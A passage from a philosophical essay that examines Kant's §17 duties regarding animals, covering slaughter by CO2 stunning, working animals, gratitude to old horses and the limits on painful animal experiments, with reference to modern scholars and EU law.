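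This difference matters for Kant's condition. When a tired worker botches a stun, the animal suffers in a killing that should have been painless. Carbon dioxide hurts and frightens the pigs even when the equipment works and nobody makes a mistake, so a manager who knows this can't claim that the suffering was an accident.

If *ohne Qual* means "without pain", stunning pigs with carbon dioxide plainly fails the condition. It probably fails even if the phrase means only "without torment". A pig that is in pain, frightened and struggling for breath is suffering something close to what people ordinarily call torment, although a defender of the method could say that this depends on how long it lasts. The pig also loses consciousness gradually, which makes it hard to call the killing swift.

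Kant's permission in §17 covers only killing without torment, whatever the killer feels about it. It is therefore not enough for a defender of slaughterhouses to say that the workers aren't cruel. They presumably take no pleasure in the animals' suffering, which Müller considers part of cruelty in the strict sense. But Kant seems to have used the word more broadly, since in the *Lectures on Ethics* he calls people who experiment on living animals cruel even though he praises their aim.

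Cost is a more serious defence. The Brussels Times reports that when the EU revised its slaughter law in 2009, member governments argued that phasing out carbon dioxide would not be economically viable. The European Commission later funded the PigStun project to test alternatives. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU continues to allow painful stunning of pigs at slaughter* said that slaughterhouses could already use the methods the project recommended. According to FarmingUK, the Commission has nevertheless ruled out a ban. In Britain, the Animal Welfare Committee (2025), which advises the government, has reviewed the evidence on high concentrations of the gas.

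Kant makes no exception for expense. If the duty not to treat animals cruelly is perfect, as Camenzind argues, a wish for cheaper pork cannot justify breaking it. To stay within what Kant permits, a slaughterhouse would have to pay for a method that spares the pigs this suffering, or stop killing them.

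## How hard may an animal be worked, and what follows when it is old?

A farm horse may pull a plough for twenty years before its owner has any reason to think about killing it. Kant covers those years in one clause of §17, which permits work within an animal's strength and adds in brackets that people have to put up with such work too. In the next sentence he discusses the horse's old age.

### A limit or a remark?

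In Gregor's English translation, the bracketed phrase reads "such work as he himself must submit to", where "he" is the person using the animal. This seems to add a second condition. Korsgaard finds it vaguely reminiscent of the golden rule, and paraphrases it as saying that we should force animals to do only the kind of work that we must do ourselves. This is her report of Kant's view, and her own test of fair work is different.

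The German gives this reading little support. In the text of the two early editions published by the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, BBAW (2018), the bracket reads *dergleichen auch wohl Menschen sich gefallen lassen müssen*, or, closely translated, "the like of which human beings, too, no doubt have to put up with". Kant is writing about human beings in general, not about the owner. The word *wohl* ("no doubt" or "I dare say") also suits an aside better than a condition. The modernised text reprinted by Lehrerfortbildung BW has *wohl auch* instead, with the same sense. Kant marks the real condition with *nur nicht* ("only not") when he says that people may make animals work, only not beyond their capacity.

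Kant also calls the golden rule trivial in a footnote to the *Groundwork* (4:430), where he says that a criminal could use it to argue with the judge who sentences him. Kant is therefore unlikely to have relied on it here without saying so.

Kant more probably added the remark in brackets to defend the permission. People have to do hard work too, so making an animal work hard is not cruel in itself. Kant's first readers would have understood this, since many peasants in East Prussia, where he lived, still owed their lords compulsory labour.

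The choice of reading affects some cases:

| Case | The owner must do such work himself | The work may be only as hard as people's work | The bracket sets no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor who has never done heavy work drives a coach horse | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| A horse works to the limit of its strength every day, in a place where nobody works that hard | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
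| A carter loads a horse beyond its strength | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Taken literally, Gregor's wording would have stopped Kant, a professor, from travelling by coach. The middle reading is more sensible, but it makes the animal's protection depend on how people treat their workers. A mine owner whose men work fourteen hours a day could work his ponies just as hard, and would have to work the ponies less if a new law shortened the men's day. Nothing else in §17 suggests that Kant meant to tie the treatment of animals to that of workers in this way.

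### Where does an animal's strength end?

If the bracket sets no limit, the limit on work depends on what Kant means by "capacity" (*Vermögen*). He must mean the work an animal can do without some bad result, because in the strictest sense no animal can do more than it is able to do. But he doesn't say which bad result he has in mind. A horse that can pull a load once without trouble may be injured by pulling it every day, and it may be in pain long before it is injured.

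Kant's reason for protecting animals suggests that suffering sets the limit on work, since the duty preserves sympathy and sympathy responds to suffering. Müller accordingly lists overwork with cruelty as a breach of the duty to oneself. But hauling may slowly wear out a horse's joints for years before its driver sees any suffering to sympathise with. He breaks Kant's rule against working an animal beyond its strength, but until he finds out, it is hard to say how he damages his own feelings.

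Wolf (1998) sums up the permission as *schonende Nutzung*, meaning gentle or sparing use. This suggests milder treatment than Kant requires. His clause allows a man to drive his horse to the edge of its strength every working day, which is hardly sparing use.

A vet could measure the limit. She would weigh a horse, have it carry a light load over a fixed course, and record its heart rate, stride and recovery time. The next day she would check it for sore muscles. She would repeat the trial with heavier loads and other horses, with rest days in between. If the readings clearly got worse above a certain load, she could express that load as a share of the horse's body weight and advise owners to stay below it.

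Her figures would not settle what Kant meant by capacity, because the warning signs may appear at different loads. A horse might recover more slowly under one weight and begin to limp only under a much heavier one, so somebody would have to decide which sign marks the limit. If the aim is to preserve people's sympathy, the limit should be the earliest reliable sign that the horse is suffering. The figures would also hold only for similar horses working for a similar time, on similar ground and in similar weather.

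### What the clause leaves out

Imagine a horse that walks in a circle all day to turn a mill. The load is well within its strength. At night the miller ties it in a stall too narrow to turn round in. It never meets another horse, and it gets just enough feed and rest to do the same the next day.

The miller has done nothing that Kant's clause on work forbids. The clause requires only enough rest to keep the work within the horse's strength, and it does not mention freedom of movement or company. The horse need not be willing, provided the miller doesn't use cruelty to make it work. Kant also doesn't say that the horse should get anything in return while it is still working. Vigilantius's lecture notes condemn leaving animals in distress and treating them without love, which might cover the narrow stall, but Kant did not put this in the book.

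Kant set stricter limits on the use of human servants, even though his legal theory brings them uncomfortably close to property. In the Doctrine of Right, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with law, he lets a master bring back a runaway servant much as he might a lost possession. But the master may never behave as the servant's owner (6:283). The master's authority comes only from a contract, and Kant thinks a contract to give up all one's freedom would be void, because whoever signed it would cease to be a person and so could have no duty to keep it.

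The master therefore may not use a servant up, the contract cannot be for life, and either side may give notice. Kant adds later that people may hire themselves out only for work that is limited in kind and amount (6:330). If a master could use a servant's strength as he pleased, he could exhaust it until the servant died or despaired, and Kant gives the enslaved Africans on the sugar islands as an example.

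The rule against using up a servant resembles the rule against working a horse beyond its strength. But Kant says that servants, as well as their master, may judge whether the work is using them up, whereas only the miller judges what his horse can bear. A servant who finds the work too hard can also leave, although this may not help him much if he is poor and has nowhere to go.

### Gratitude for long service

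Kant also says that an owner should be grateful to a horse that has worked for many years. Between human beings, gratitude is one of three duties of love, together with beneficence and sympathy (6:452). Someone who does good to another person puts that person under an obligation (6:450), and gratitude is the response to that obligation.

This doesn't fit a horse very well. In Kant's view a horse cannot put anyone under an obligation, and it pulled the plough because somebody had harnessed it, not out of kindness. According to the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant dealt with this by saying that a dog's long and faithful service is *analogous* to human service and so deserves a reward. In the book he doesn't need the analogy, because there the owner's duty to be grateful is owed only to himself. Müller takes this to mean that people should let themselves feel grateful to old animals, and act on the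 feeling, to become more capable of gratitude in general.

The owner therefore has to act as well as feel. In *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, Heike Baranzke counts gratitude to animals among the duties of love, although she thinks it rests on a perfect duty to oneself. In the text printed by BBAW, Kant explains that love in this part of his ethics is a maxim of goodwill that leads to doing good, rather than a feeling (6:449). If Baranzke is right, an owner who feels affection for his old horse but lets it go hungry has not done what Kant asks.

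Long before Kant, the Greek biographer Plutarch recommended gratitude to horses and dogs, as Müller notes. In his life of Cato the Elder, Plutarch criticises the Roman statesman for selling slaves who had grown old, and says that he himself would not sell even an old ox that had worked for him. According to Korsgaard, Kant told his students, with some approval, that Athens punished people who let an aged workhorse starve.

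### "As if they were members of the household"

Kant compares the old horse or dog to *Hausgenossen*, literally people who share a house. Some farm labourers also went by that name. According to Müller, they owned no house, land or livestock and could not use the village's common land. The villagers they worked for had almost no duties towards them. On this reading, Kant is comparing the horse to someone whom people may thank for his service but do not strictly owe thanks.

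This reading may be too bleak. In the Doctrine of Right, published in the same year as §17, Kant uses *Hausgenossen* for household servants (6:283), who have a contract and may give notice. A horse or dog that has spent its life on its owner's property is more like a household servant than an outside labourer. Müller's evidence shows what the word could mean in the countryside, but Kant's own usage is a better guide to what he meant.

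Korsgaard asks why Kant says only "as if". He probably does so because a servant, however poor, is a person who can put his master under an obligation, and a horse can't. The comparison is also narrower than English summaries suggest. Korsgaard reports Kant as saying that such animals should be *treated* as if they were members of the household. In the German, the comparison is in brackets after the words about gratitude for long service, and Kant doesn't extend it to the rest of the animal's life, so he isn't saying that a young horse should have a servant's working conditions.

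### May the owner kill a healthy old horse?

Suppose a horse has pulled a brewer's wagon for eighteen years. It is healthy but can no longer do the work, and the brewer is tired of paying for its feed. May he have it killed painlessly?

Kant's permission to kill animals quickly and without torment does not depend on why the animal is killed, so it seems to cover this case. But in the next sentence he asks the brewer to be grateful, and he doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. Korsgaard says that Kant has "hard words", in both the lectures and the book, for people who shoot horses or dogs that are no longer useful, but the book does not mention shooting. Müller observes that Kant is concerned with cruelty and ingratitude, not killing.

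The remark about Athens doesn't decide the matter either, because a horse that starves to death suffers terribly, and Kant's rule against torment already forbids that.

It is hard to see how the brewer could thank the horse for its service by having it killed as soon as the service ends, even if he says he is grateful, gives it a last good summer and pays a skilled man to shoot it. Killing it this way would be kind if it were in constant pain. But this horse is well, and the brewer wants it dead because it has stopped being useful.

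In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant says that when a dog is too old to serve, its master ought to keep it until it dies. If he shoots it because it can no longer work, he breaks no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge what he does, but he damages his own humanity. The passage comes only from students' notes, though.

The book's argument leads to a similar but less strict result. A permission, in Kant's sense, is only the absence of an opposing duty, so it cannot outweigh one. If gratitude requires the brewer to keep his horse, he has no permission to kill it, so whether he may kill it depends on how much gratitude requires.

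Kant regards duties of love as wide, meaning they leave room for judgment (6:450). He says people should help others in need according to their means (6:453), but not so much that they come to need help themselves (6:454). He is writing about helping human beings, but it would be strange if he expected people to make greater sacrifices for a horse.

On this standard the brewer should keep the horse, because he can easily afford the feed. If he has it killed to save a little money, he lets a small gain override his gratitude, and he makes it easier to do the same thing next time. But a widow who could feed her old horse only by giving her children less to eat ought to look for someone who will take it. If nobody will, she can have it killed painlessly without being ungrateful. Even if gratitude to animals is as strict as a perfect duty, she isn't setting it aside for the sake of an inclination,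 because she has a duty to feed her children.

The brewer might try to avoid the problem by selling the horse to a dealer, who then has it killed. The horse never worked for the dealer, so he has nothing to be grateful for, and Kant's general permission covers what he does. But the brewer knows what will happen and sells the horse for the same reason he would have had it shot, so Plutarch's complaint about Cato applies to him too.

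Gratitude protects only animals that have been useful for a long time. If a young horse goes lame in its first month of work, it has given its owner almost nothing to be grateful for. He may have it killed painlessly to save the cost of feeding it, even though it would lose many more years of life than the brewer's horse would.

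## Which painful experiments are allowed?

Kant allows us to kill animals and make them work, but not to torment them in doing so. Experiments are the only use of animals for which he considers torment itself, and he doesn't condemn all of it. In Gregor's translation of §17, he abhors "agonizing physical experiments" that serve "mere speculation", when people could reach the same end without them (6:443). By "physical" he means experiments in natural science. He doesn't explain how an experiment's being merely speculative relates to its being unnecessary, so it is unclear exactly which painful experiments he allows.

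### Experiments in Kant's day

People were already arguing about vivisection (experiments on living animals) in the eighteenth century, as Baranzke notes in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*. One of the best-known experimenters was Albrecht von Haller, a Swiss physiologist and poet whose verse Kant quotes a few pages after §17 (6:449). In 1752 Haller told the scientific society in Göttingen which parts of the body can feel. He had used 190 animals since the beginning of 1751. He exposed a nerve, tendon or membrane, waited until the animal was quiet, and then cut the part, burned it or put something corrosive on it. If the animal struggled or cried out, he concluded that the part could feel. He found that nerves could feel and tendons could not.

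Haller admitted that his experiments were cruel, and said he overcame his reluctance only by thinking of the benefit to mankind. Some of the benefit was real, since surgeons had been afraid to touch tendons because they thought them extremely sensitive. But he became famous for what the experiments contributed to the theory of nerves and muscles, so it is hard to say whether their purpose was practical or speculative.

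Other experiments were only demonstrations. Travelling lecturers would put a bird or some other small animal under a glass, pump out the air and let the audience watch it suffocate. James Ferguson, a Scottish lecturer, thought this too shocking for humane spectators and recommended using a bladder instead, to show what happens to the lungs. If the audience could learn the same thing from the bladder, the animal suffered unnecessarily and for theory alone, which Kant condemns on any reading of his words.

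### Two conditions or one?

Korsgaard says it is hard to know how much Kant means to limit experiments, because the two requirements might work together or separately. Kant might condemn an agonizing experiment only if it is both speculative and avoidable, or he might condemn it if it is either one.

| Agonizing experiment | Example | If both faults are needed | If either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
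| Speculative and avoidable | Suffocating a bird to show an audience that animals need air | Condemned | Condemned |
| Speculative and unavoidable | Cutting into a conscious dog to learn how a nerve works, with no use in view | Not condemned | Condemned |
| Practical and avoidable | Testing a cleaning product in rabbits' eyes when a test on cells would do | Not condemned | Condemned |
| Practical and unavoidable | Making a dog diabetic to find a treatment for diabetes | Not condemned | Not condemned |

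The grammar favours requiring both qualifications. In German the second is a conditional clause, *wenn auch ohne sie der Zweck erreicht werden könnte*, and it follows the words about speculation without an "or". A clause in that position normally narrows what comes before it.

This seems to have the absurd result that Kant would tolerate torment that achieves nothing, as in the case of the cleaning product, merely because the aim is practical. He probably wouldn't, because earlier in the same sentence he condemns violent and cruel treatment in general. A manufacturer who blinds rabbits when he could have used cells torments them to save himself trouble, which is clearly cruel. So Kant can condemn every avoidable agonizing experiment, even if his words about experiments cover only the speculative ones.

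In the remaining case, the physiologist studies the dog's exposed nerve only to learn how it works, and he has no other way of finding out. The better reading is that Kant doesn't condemn him here, although the word "mere" suggests that Kant thinks little of his motive. If Kant condemned all agonizing experiments done for the sake of theory, it would be pointless for him to add the condition that the end could be achieved without them. This doesn't mean he approves of the physiologist, since he names only the experiments he abhors and doesn't list those he accepts.

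### What counts as "mere speculation"?

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant calls theoretical knowledge speculative if it concerns something that no one can reach in any experience (A634/B662). No experiment could be speculative in that sense, because experiments are a way of gaining experience. In §17 he must be using the word more loosely, to mean inquiry that aims only at knowledge.

It isn't obvious whether this includes basic research. Kitcher (2015), a philosopher, observes in *Experimental Animals* that the overwhelming majority of animal experiments promise no specific way of tackling a major disease. An honest researcher would usually have to justify the animals' deaths by the benefits that may one day come from understanding how animals develop or how their metabolism works. Kitcher thinks the record of basic research can justify it in general, but he calls the existing defences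 "impressionistic" because nobody has systematically reviewed which kinds of experiment led to which benefits.

A researcher who sincerely hopes that her results will eventually help patients is not engaged in *mere* speculation. But nearly every researcher could claim to have this hope, as Haller did. If a vague hope is enough, hardly anything counts as mere speculation except demonstrations and experiments done out of idle curiosity. Much basic research would also count as mere speculation if the researcher had to have a definite use in mind.

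Kant considers the duty regarding animals a duty to oneself, so he has reason to care about the experimenter's actual aim. Two physiologists might perform the same painful operation on dogs, one to treat epilepsy and the other to win an argument with a rival. Kant could judge the two men differently, even though the dogs would suffer equally and an inspector would find it hard to tell which man had which aim.

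### Good purposes and Leibniz's worm

According to Collins's lecture notes, Kant gave his students a simpler rule. He said that anatomists who experiment on living animals are cruel, but that this is acceptable because the cruelty is "employed for a good purpose" (27:460, also cited by Camenzind). In the notes, he doesn't require that there be no other way to achieve the purpose.

Kant adds in the notes that animals count as instruments of human beings. But its purpose must be what makes vivisection acceptable, because an animal is just as much an instrument to someone who torments it for sport, and Kant rejects such cruelty in the same passage. He doesn't say which purposes are good, so a student might have left the lecture believing that knowledge for its own sake was one of them. Kant is at least more suspicious of that purpose in the book.

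The story of Leibniz and the worm comes from the same part of the lectures, and it shows that Kant did not object to curiosity about animals. Leibniz learned what he wanted without hurting the worm. Kant also says in the *Lectures on Ethics* that the more people observe animals, the more they love them, because they see how well animals look after their young. Studying animals can therefore strengthen the feeling that §17 is meant to protect.

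Some Kantians have drawn broader conclusions from the worm example. Lara Denis argued in 2000 that Kant went further than a utilitarian would, because he recognised duties regarding insects. Camenzind considers this outdated because scientists have since published new findings on whether insects can feel, and if those findings are convincing, utilitarians will have to count insects too. He adds that Kant does not respect the worm itself in a moral sense.

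### Does a good purpose excuse cruelty?

If vivisection is cruel but acceptable, as Kant told his students, it is hard to see how he could later write that cruel treatment of animals violates a duty to oneself. Camenzind turned this difficulty into an objection. He summarised it in the *Kant2015 Abstractheft* (2015), the book of abstracts for a Kant congress in Vienna, and published the paper in 2018. He relies only on Kant's own principles, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

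1. People have a perfect duty to themselves not to treat animals violently and cruelly.
2. An agonizing experiment treats an animal violently and cruelly, whatever the experimenter hopes to achieve.
3. A good purpose doesn't excuse breaking a perfect duty, even if morality requires people to pursue that purpose.
4. Agonizing experiments are therefore wrong even when they serve a morally required purpose.

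The third step has some force in Kant's system, where helping others is only an imperfect duty. A person may not steal to give to the poor, because he can be generous in other ways. By the same reasoning, a doctor's duty to help the sick would not entitle him to torment dogs.

A Kantian can object to the second step that if Kant had thought every agonizing experiment cruel in the forbidden sense, he would not have needed to mention speculation or avoidability. So in the book, cruelty must involve more than causing agony, perhaps causing it without an adequate reason. Collins's notes use the word more broadly, but the book takes precedence over them.

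This is a good account of what Kant believed, but Camenzind can reply that Kant wasn't entitled to believe it. Kant objects to cruelty in §17 because it dulls sympathy. Hearing a dog howl may well dull an experimenter's sympathy as much when he is looking for a cure as when he is merely curious. Kant himself thought that doctors became hardened, even though their purpose is as good as any.

The Kantian might answer that much depends on how the experimenter behaves. If he regrets the pain, relieves it where he can and stops as soon as he has his result, he still acts on his sympathy even while he overrides it. This is possible, but we can't know by reflection alone how many experimenters keep it up for thirty years.

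If Baranzke is right about the basis of the duty, an experimenter could not defend himself by showing that his feelings were intact. In *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* she argues that the claim about dulled feelings is not Kant's strongest argument, because it depends on psychological evidence. She relies instead on Kant's placing of the ban among the perfect duties to oneself, rather than among the duties to other people or the duties of self-improvement. She concludes that the wrong lies in failing as a moral being, whatever happens to one's character later. But Kant's explanation in §17 is about feelings, and the reason he gives there is stronger evidence than where he placed the paragraph.

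The third step of Camenzind's argument is also open to question. A perfect duty allows no exception in favour of *inclination* (4:421), but a researcher trying to cure a disease may be acting on a duty instead. Kant says that two duties cannot conflict but the grounds for them can, in which case the stronger ground prevails (6:224). He even raises doubts about the strictest duty to oneself. After condemning suicide, he asks, without answering, whether a man bitten by a mad dog does wrong if he kills himself to avoid infecting others, and whether people may risk their lives by being inoculated against smallpox (6:423–424).

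On the other hand, Kant was reluctant to allow exceptions for the sake of helping people. In an essay published in 1797, the same year as §17, he denied that anyone may lie to a murderer to save a friend (8:425–430). A defender of medical experiments therefore has to explain why finding a cure is a stronger ground than preserving one's sympathy. Kant's principles leave room for such an explanation, but he doesn't give one.

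### Banting and Best's dogs

For centuries, children who developed type 1 diabetes soon died of it. In the early twentieth century, fortunate patients lived for about a year after diagnosis, under severe restrictions. Kitcher describes how two young Canadian researchers, Frederick Banting and Charles Best, changed this in the summer of 1921. They isolated insulin, a substance from the pancreas, and used it to keep a dog alive for ten weeks after it had lost its pancreas. At least ten more dogs died in later experiments from diabetes the researchers had induced.

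Producers then began to extract insulin in large quantities from cattle, and by 1923 it was available in many countries. It was sometimes impure, and local doctors often couldn't tell an insulin overdose from an oncoming diabetic coma. But young diabetics now had a serious chance of decades of fairly normal life.

An untreated diabetic dog grows thirsty and weak and wastes away. The suffering can last for weeks, so it is fair to treat this as the kind of case Kant had in mind, even though "agonizing" may not be the first word one would use for it.

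Banting and Best's experiments on dogs clearly had a practical purpose, and in 1921 there seems to have been no acceptable alternative. They had no cell cultures on which to test the extract. They could have injected it straight into dying patients, but many of these were children who could not have understood the risk, and Kant forbids using a person as a mere means. Since the experiments were practical and unavoidable, Kant does not condemn them on either reading of his clause.

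This verdict applies to the project as a whole, but not necessarily to the use of each dog. If one of the later dogs died only because someone repeated a test whose result was already certain, the researchers could have achieved their end without that death.

Camenzind's argument leads to the opposite verdict. If the dogs suffered agony, Banting and Best violated a duty to themselves, however many children they saved. Most people will find this hard to accept, but that doesn't refute Camenzind, who is criticising Kant on Kant's own terms and need not defend the result himself. It does show that Kant would have had to give up even life-saving experiments, if they caused agony, to apply his ban on cruelty without exception.

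Kitcher sees no reason to doubt that the two men were attached to their dogs, and well-known photographs show them with the animals. This gives only weak support to the Kantian who says that an experimenter can keep his sympathy, because people tend to look fond of their dogs in photographs.

The case is persuasive partly because the benefits were so great, with millions of lives saved, and the harm so small, which is why Kitcher calls it very special. Kant's clause, however, depends only on the aim and on whether there was another way to achieve it. He would have judged the experiments the same way if the extract had been useless. The clause would also give him no ground to object if ten thousand dogs had died in agony for a slightly better hay fever treatment, as long as nobody could have found it otherwise.

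### Replacement, reduction and refinement

The rules that scientists follow today go back to *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959) by William Russell and Rex Burch, two English scientists. They proposed what people now call the three Rs. Camenzind explains them as conditions that an experiment must meet:

- Replacement: no method without animals could do the job.
- Reduction: the researchers use no more animals than necessary.
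- Refinement: they cause the animals as little harm as possible.

Camenzind thinks Kant agrees with these principles. This claim is closest to true for replacement, which resembles Kant's condition that the end could not be achieved without the experiment. But Russell and Burch's replacement principle applies to experiments for any purpose. If Kant's two conditions apply jointly, his clause requires replacement only in speculative experiments, and the requirement to replace practical ones has to come from his general ban on cruelty.

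Kant mentions neither reduction nor refinement, though a Kantian can derive something like them. If six dogs are enough to answer a question, the experiment on the seventh is avoidable. If a painkiller would not spoil the result, the researcher can reach her end without an *agonizing* experiment, so withholding it is avoidable cruelty. Haller had no reliable anaesthetic to give his animals, but a modern physiologist can operate on an unconscious animal and kill it before it wakes. She does nothing agonizing, so only Kant's permission for quick, painless killing applies to her.

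The limits derived from Kant are sometimes weaker than the three Rs. Taking a few drops of blood from a hundred mice when fifty would do causes no agony, so it isn't clear that Kant could object, though Russell and Burch would.

In another respect, Kant may be stricter than the three principles. They limit how researchers pursue a goal but don't exclude any goal as unworthy. If Kant condemns an agonizing experiment whenever its purpose is mere speculation, he would forbid some experiments that satisfy all three principles.

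### Weighing harm against benefit

European Union law adds a test that Kant lacks. Before researchers may begin a project, a public authority must judge whether the expected results justify the animals' suffering. Camenzind reports that most European regulations on animal experiments now include an analysis of this kind. Directive 2010/63, which has governed animal experiments in the EU since 2013, treats the animal's pain as a harm in its own right. Early animal protection laws rested instead on the idea that people who are cruel to animals become dangerous to other people, according to *Brutalisation Argument*, a short entry by the German bioethics centre DRZE.

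The experiments that killed ten thousand dogs for a better hay fever treatment would pass Kant's conditions, because their purpose was practical and there was no alternative. But an authority applying the directive ought to refuse permission, because the gain is far too small. Camenzind uses this difference to argue against Federica Basaglia, who claimed that Kant's position on experiments was about as strong as that of the utilitarian Peter Singer. Camenzind is right about the conditions Kant states, but if his own argument from perfect duty succeeds, Kant's principles forbid agonizing experiments that a utilitarian would allow.

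The directive also comes closer to setting an absolute limit by forbidding procedures that cause severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve, although a member state may ask for an exception. It is more permissive than Kant in other ways. It lists basic research among the legitimate purposes of animal experiments, and it protects only vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, which excludes animals like Leibniz's worm.

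Kitcher argues that defenders of basic research should admit they cannot weigh its expected benefits against the animals' suffering, because nobody knows what the benefits will be. He also reports the objection that adding up benefits overlooks the individual animal, which suffers no matter how many others gain.

Kitcher proposes changing the membership of the committees that oversee experiments, which medical professionals usually dominate. He would give more places to people who suffer from the disease being studied and to experts who know how the species normally lives and what hurts it. He would also add a large group of open-minded outsiders and keep only a few medical researchers. Kant leaves the judgment to the experimenter's conscience. That fits a duty to oneself, but the experimenter may badly want to go ahead.

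The directive requires researchers to classify procedures by severity, which gives a rough idea of how many experiments Kant's clause concerns. In the European Commission's statistics for 2022, about half of all uses of animals were mild and roughly a tenth were severe. Most of the rest were moderate, and in a small share the animals never woke from the anaesthetic. Kant's word *martervoll* ("full of torture") fits the severe cases and perhaps some of the moderate ones. In §17 he does not discuss experiments that hurt an animal only as much as an injection does.

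### When another method becomes available

Kant's condition about avoidable experiments becomes more demanding as science advances, because researchers may find ways to achieve the same end without animals. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in research. It aims to stop using animals in official safety tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergies by the end of 2026, and to stop testing botulinum toxin on mice in 2027.

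Botulinum toxin is the poison in Botox, which doctors use to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. It is so strong that manufacturers have to check the potency of each batch. In the traditional test, technicians inject groups of mice with different doses to find the dose that kills half of them. The mice become paralysed and suffocate, which is agonizing. For a long time there was no good substitute, until the manufacturer Allergan developed a test on cells, which American regulators approved in 2011.

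The mouse test has a practical purpose, since nobody wants to inject a patient with an unknown dose. If Kant condemns only experiments that are both speculative and avoidable, his clause does not forbid the mouse test, even now that the cell test exists. But the clause does forbid it if being avoidable is enough, and his general ban on cruelty may be applied with the same result. Kant would then condemn a company for killing mice when it could use the cell test, if its reason is that it has already paid for the equipment, although the same mouse test may have been permissible thirty years ago.

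A company without its own cell test has a better excuse, at least while it is developing one. It might also say that its regulator accepts only results from mice, so it cannot achieve its end of getting a licence to sell the drug without them. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what the end is. If the end is to find out whether a batch is safe, the cells may already be good enough, and the company is using mice because of the regulator's rule.

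## How much protection does this leave animals?

Kant asks an owner to be grateful to his old horse, which Camenzind notes is more than any current animal welfare law requires. Kant also forbids tormenting animals for fun or convenience. Several modern Kantians conclude that animals lose little by having no claims of their own, because people's duties to themselves already protect animals.

### The defenders' case

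Altman (2018), in *Animal Suffering and Moral Salience*, counts himself and Patrick Kain among the Kantians who find Kant's stated view plausible. He counts Allen Wood and Korsgaard among those who reject it and look for duties owed to animals themselves. Lara Denis, Oliver Sensen and Federica Basaglia have also defended at least part of Kant's view.

They begin by arguing that what a duty requires need not depend on whom it is owed to. A man may owe it to himself, his wife or his employer to stop drinking, and in each case he has to stop. In the same way, a duty to oneself might forbid everything that a duty to the animal would forbid.

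Sensen and Heike Baranzke add that Kant took duties to oneself very seriously. In *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, Baranzke connects the perfect duties to oneself with his account of human dignity. According to Camenzind, Basaglia sees two further advantages. Unlike utilitarianism, Kant's ethics does not let the interests of a majority override those of a minority. And unlike Schopenhauer's, it does not make morality depend on compassion, which some people have much less of than others. The second advantage is limited, because Kant's argument about animals depends on preserving sympathy, and some people have little sympathy to preserve.

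Defenders also claim that Kant's duties reach far in practice. According to Camenzind, Altman considers killing animals for trivial culinary pleasures, working them, hunting them for sport and experimenting on them, and concludes that Kant's results "do not contradict animal rights and animal welfare theories". Kain doubts that Kant demands much less regard for animals than many of his rivals do. *Kantian duties towards nature* (2006) claims more modestly that Kant's position is not significantly worse than its competitors, and objects that many critics have read him selectively.

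### How much weight do duties to oneself carry?

According to Collins's notes, Kant told his students that duties to oneself "take first rank" (27:341). Zanchet (2022), in *Sobre os animais*, an article on self-deception and the treatment of animals, explains this rank by Kant's view that someone who wrongs another person loses worth in that situation, but someone who violates a duty to himself loses his inner worth completely (27:344).

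Müller thinks duties to oneself do not win every conflict. They come first only in the sense that a person who holds himself to no standard can't keep his duties to others either. If a landowner could save his neighbours from starving by ploughing up a wild valley whose grandeur moves him, he ought to plough it, even though he would lose a chance to cultivate his love of nature. Likewise, Müller says, Kant cannot put sympathy with animals first when this would reduce other people's happiness, for example by making it harder for them to earn a living or by denying them a favourite dish.

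This is convincing for the imperfect duty to *strengthen* one's sympathy, but less so for the ban on cruelty. Helping others is itself an imperfect duty, so a cook who torments geese to please his guests can't excuse himself by saying that he ought to make the guests happy.

Müller also objects that "perfect" does not mean "more important". Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, agrees that imperfect duties are no less obligatory than perfect ones. But a perfect duty leaves a person fewer ways to comply, which matters for the geese.

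The defenders are therefore right that the ban on cruelty is strict, in that it binds people firmly where it applies. But how well Kant protects animals also depends on how much of the harm people do to them falls under his duties. A law that punished the theft of the crown jewels with life imprisonment would be very strict, but it would not protect other property.

### Müller's table

In Kant's view, people have duties regarding an animal only because their treatment of it affects human beings. Müller tests this by asking whether an act is good, neutral or bad for animals, and whether it is good, neutral or bad for the natural feelings that help people act morally, such as sympathy and gratitude. The answers give nine possible combinations. Müller's table has entries only where an act is good for both or bad for both, but cases for the other seven aren't hard to find.

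| | Good for moral feelings | Neutral for moral feelings | Bad for moral feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for animals | Nursing an injured dog out of sympathy | Buying free-range eggs only because they are on offer | Watching so many films of suffering animals, in order to help them, that one becomes numb |
| Neutral for animals | Remembering a dead horse with gratitude | Buying a dog a blue lead instead of a red one | Smashing crystals for the sake of it |
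| Bad for animals | Sacrificing a bull to thank the gods | Buying pork without ever seeing how the pig lived | Tormenting a cat for fun |

Kant's verdict depends only on the column. He encourages everything in the left-hand column, is indifferent to the middle one and discourages everything in the right-hand one. His view therefore works well as long as people's feelings and animals' interests align, as they do for the injured dog and the tormented cat.

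Cultivating a moral feeling does not protect the bull. A worshipper who sacrifices it exercises his gratitude, and if the priest kills it quickly, nothing in §17 forbids the sacrifice. Müller also imagines someone who takes a cat for a drive. The cat pants in panic, but its expression looks like an excited human smile, so its owner shares what he takes to be its joy and plans more outings. Sharing that feeling is good practice for his dealings with people, whose smiles usually mean that they are happy.

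Timmermann quotes a more extreme example from Wood. If torturing kittens let people vent their aggression and made them kinder to other people, Kant's argument would seem to make it a duty. Timmermann thinks that people who mistreat animals are in fact more likely to treat other people badly. That makes Wood's case imaginary, but it also means that Kant's argument protects the kittens only because of a fact about human psychology that could have been different.

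Investigating how farms treat animals would help them, but the investigator may see so much suffering that she can no longer sympathise with anyone, or she may come to despise human beings. Kant warns against misanthropy (6:466), so Müller concludes that Kant would have to advise her to look away.

Nurses also risk dulling their feelings, yet nobody concludes that they should stay away from their patients. A nurse has a reason to take that risk because she owes something to her patients. Kant holds that an investigator owes nothing to the animals she experiments on, so he can't give her the same reason.

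### Suffering that nobody sees

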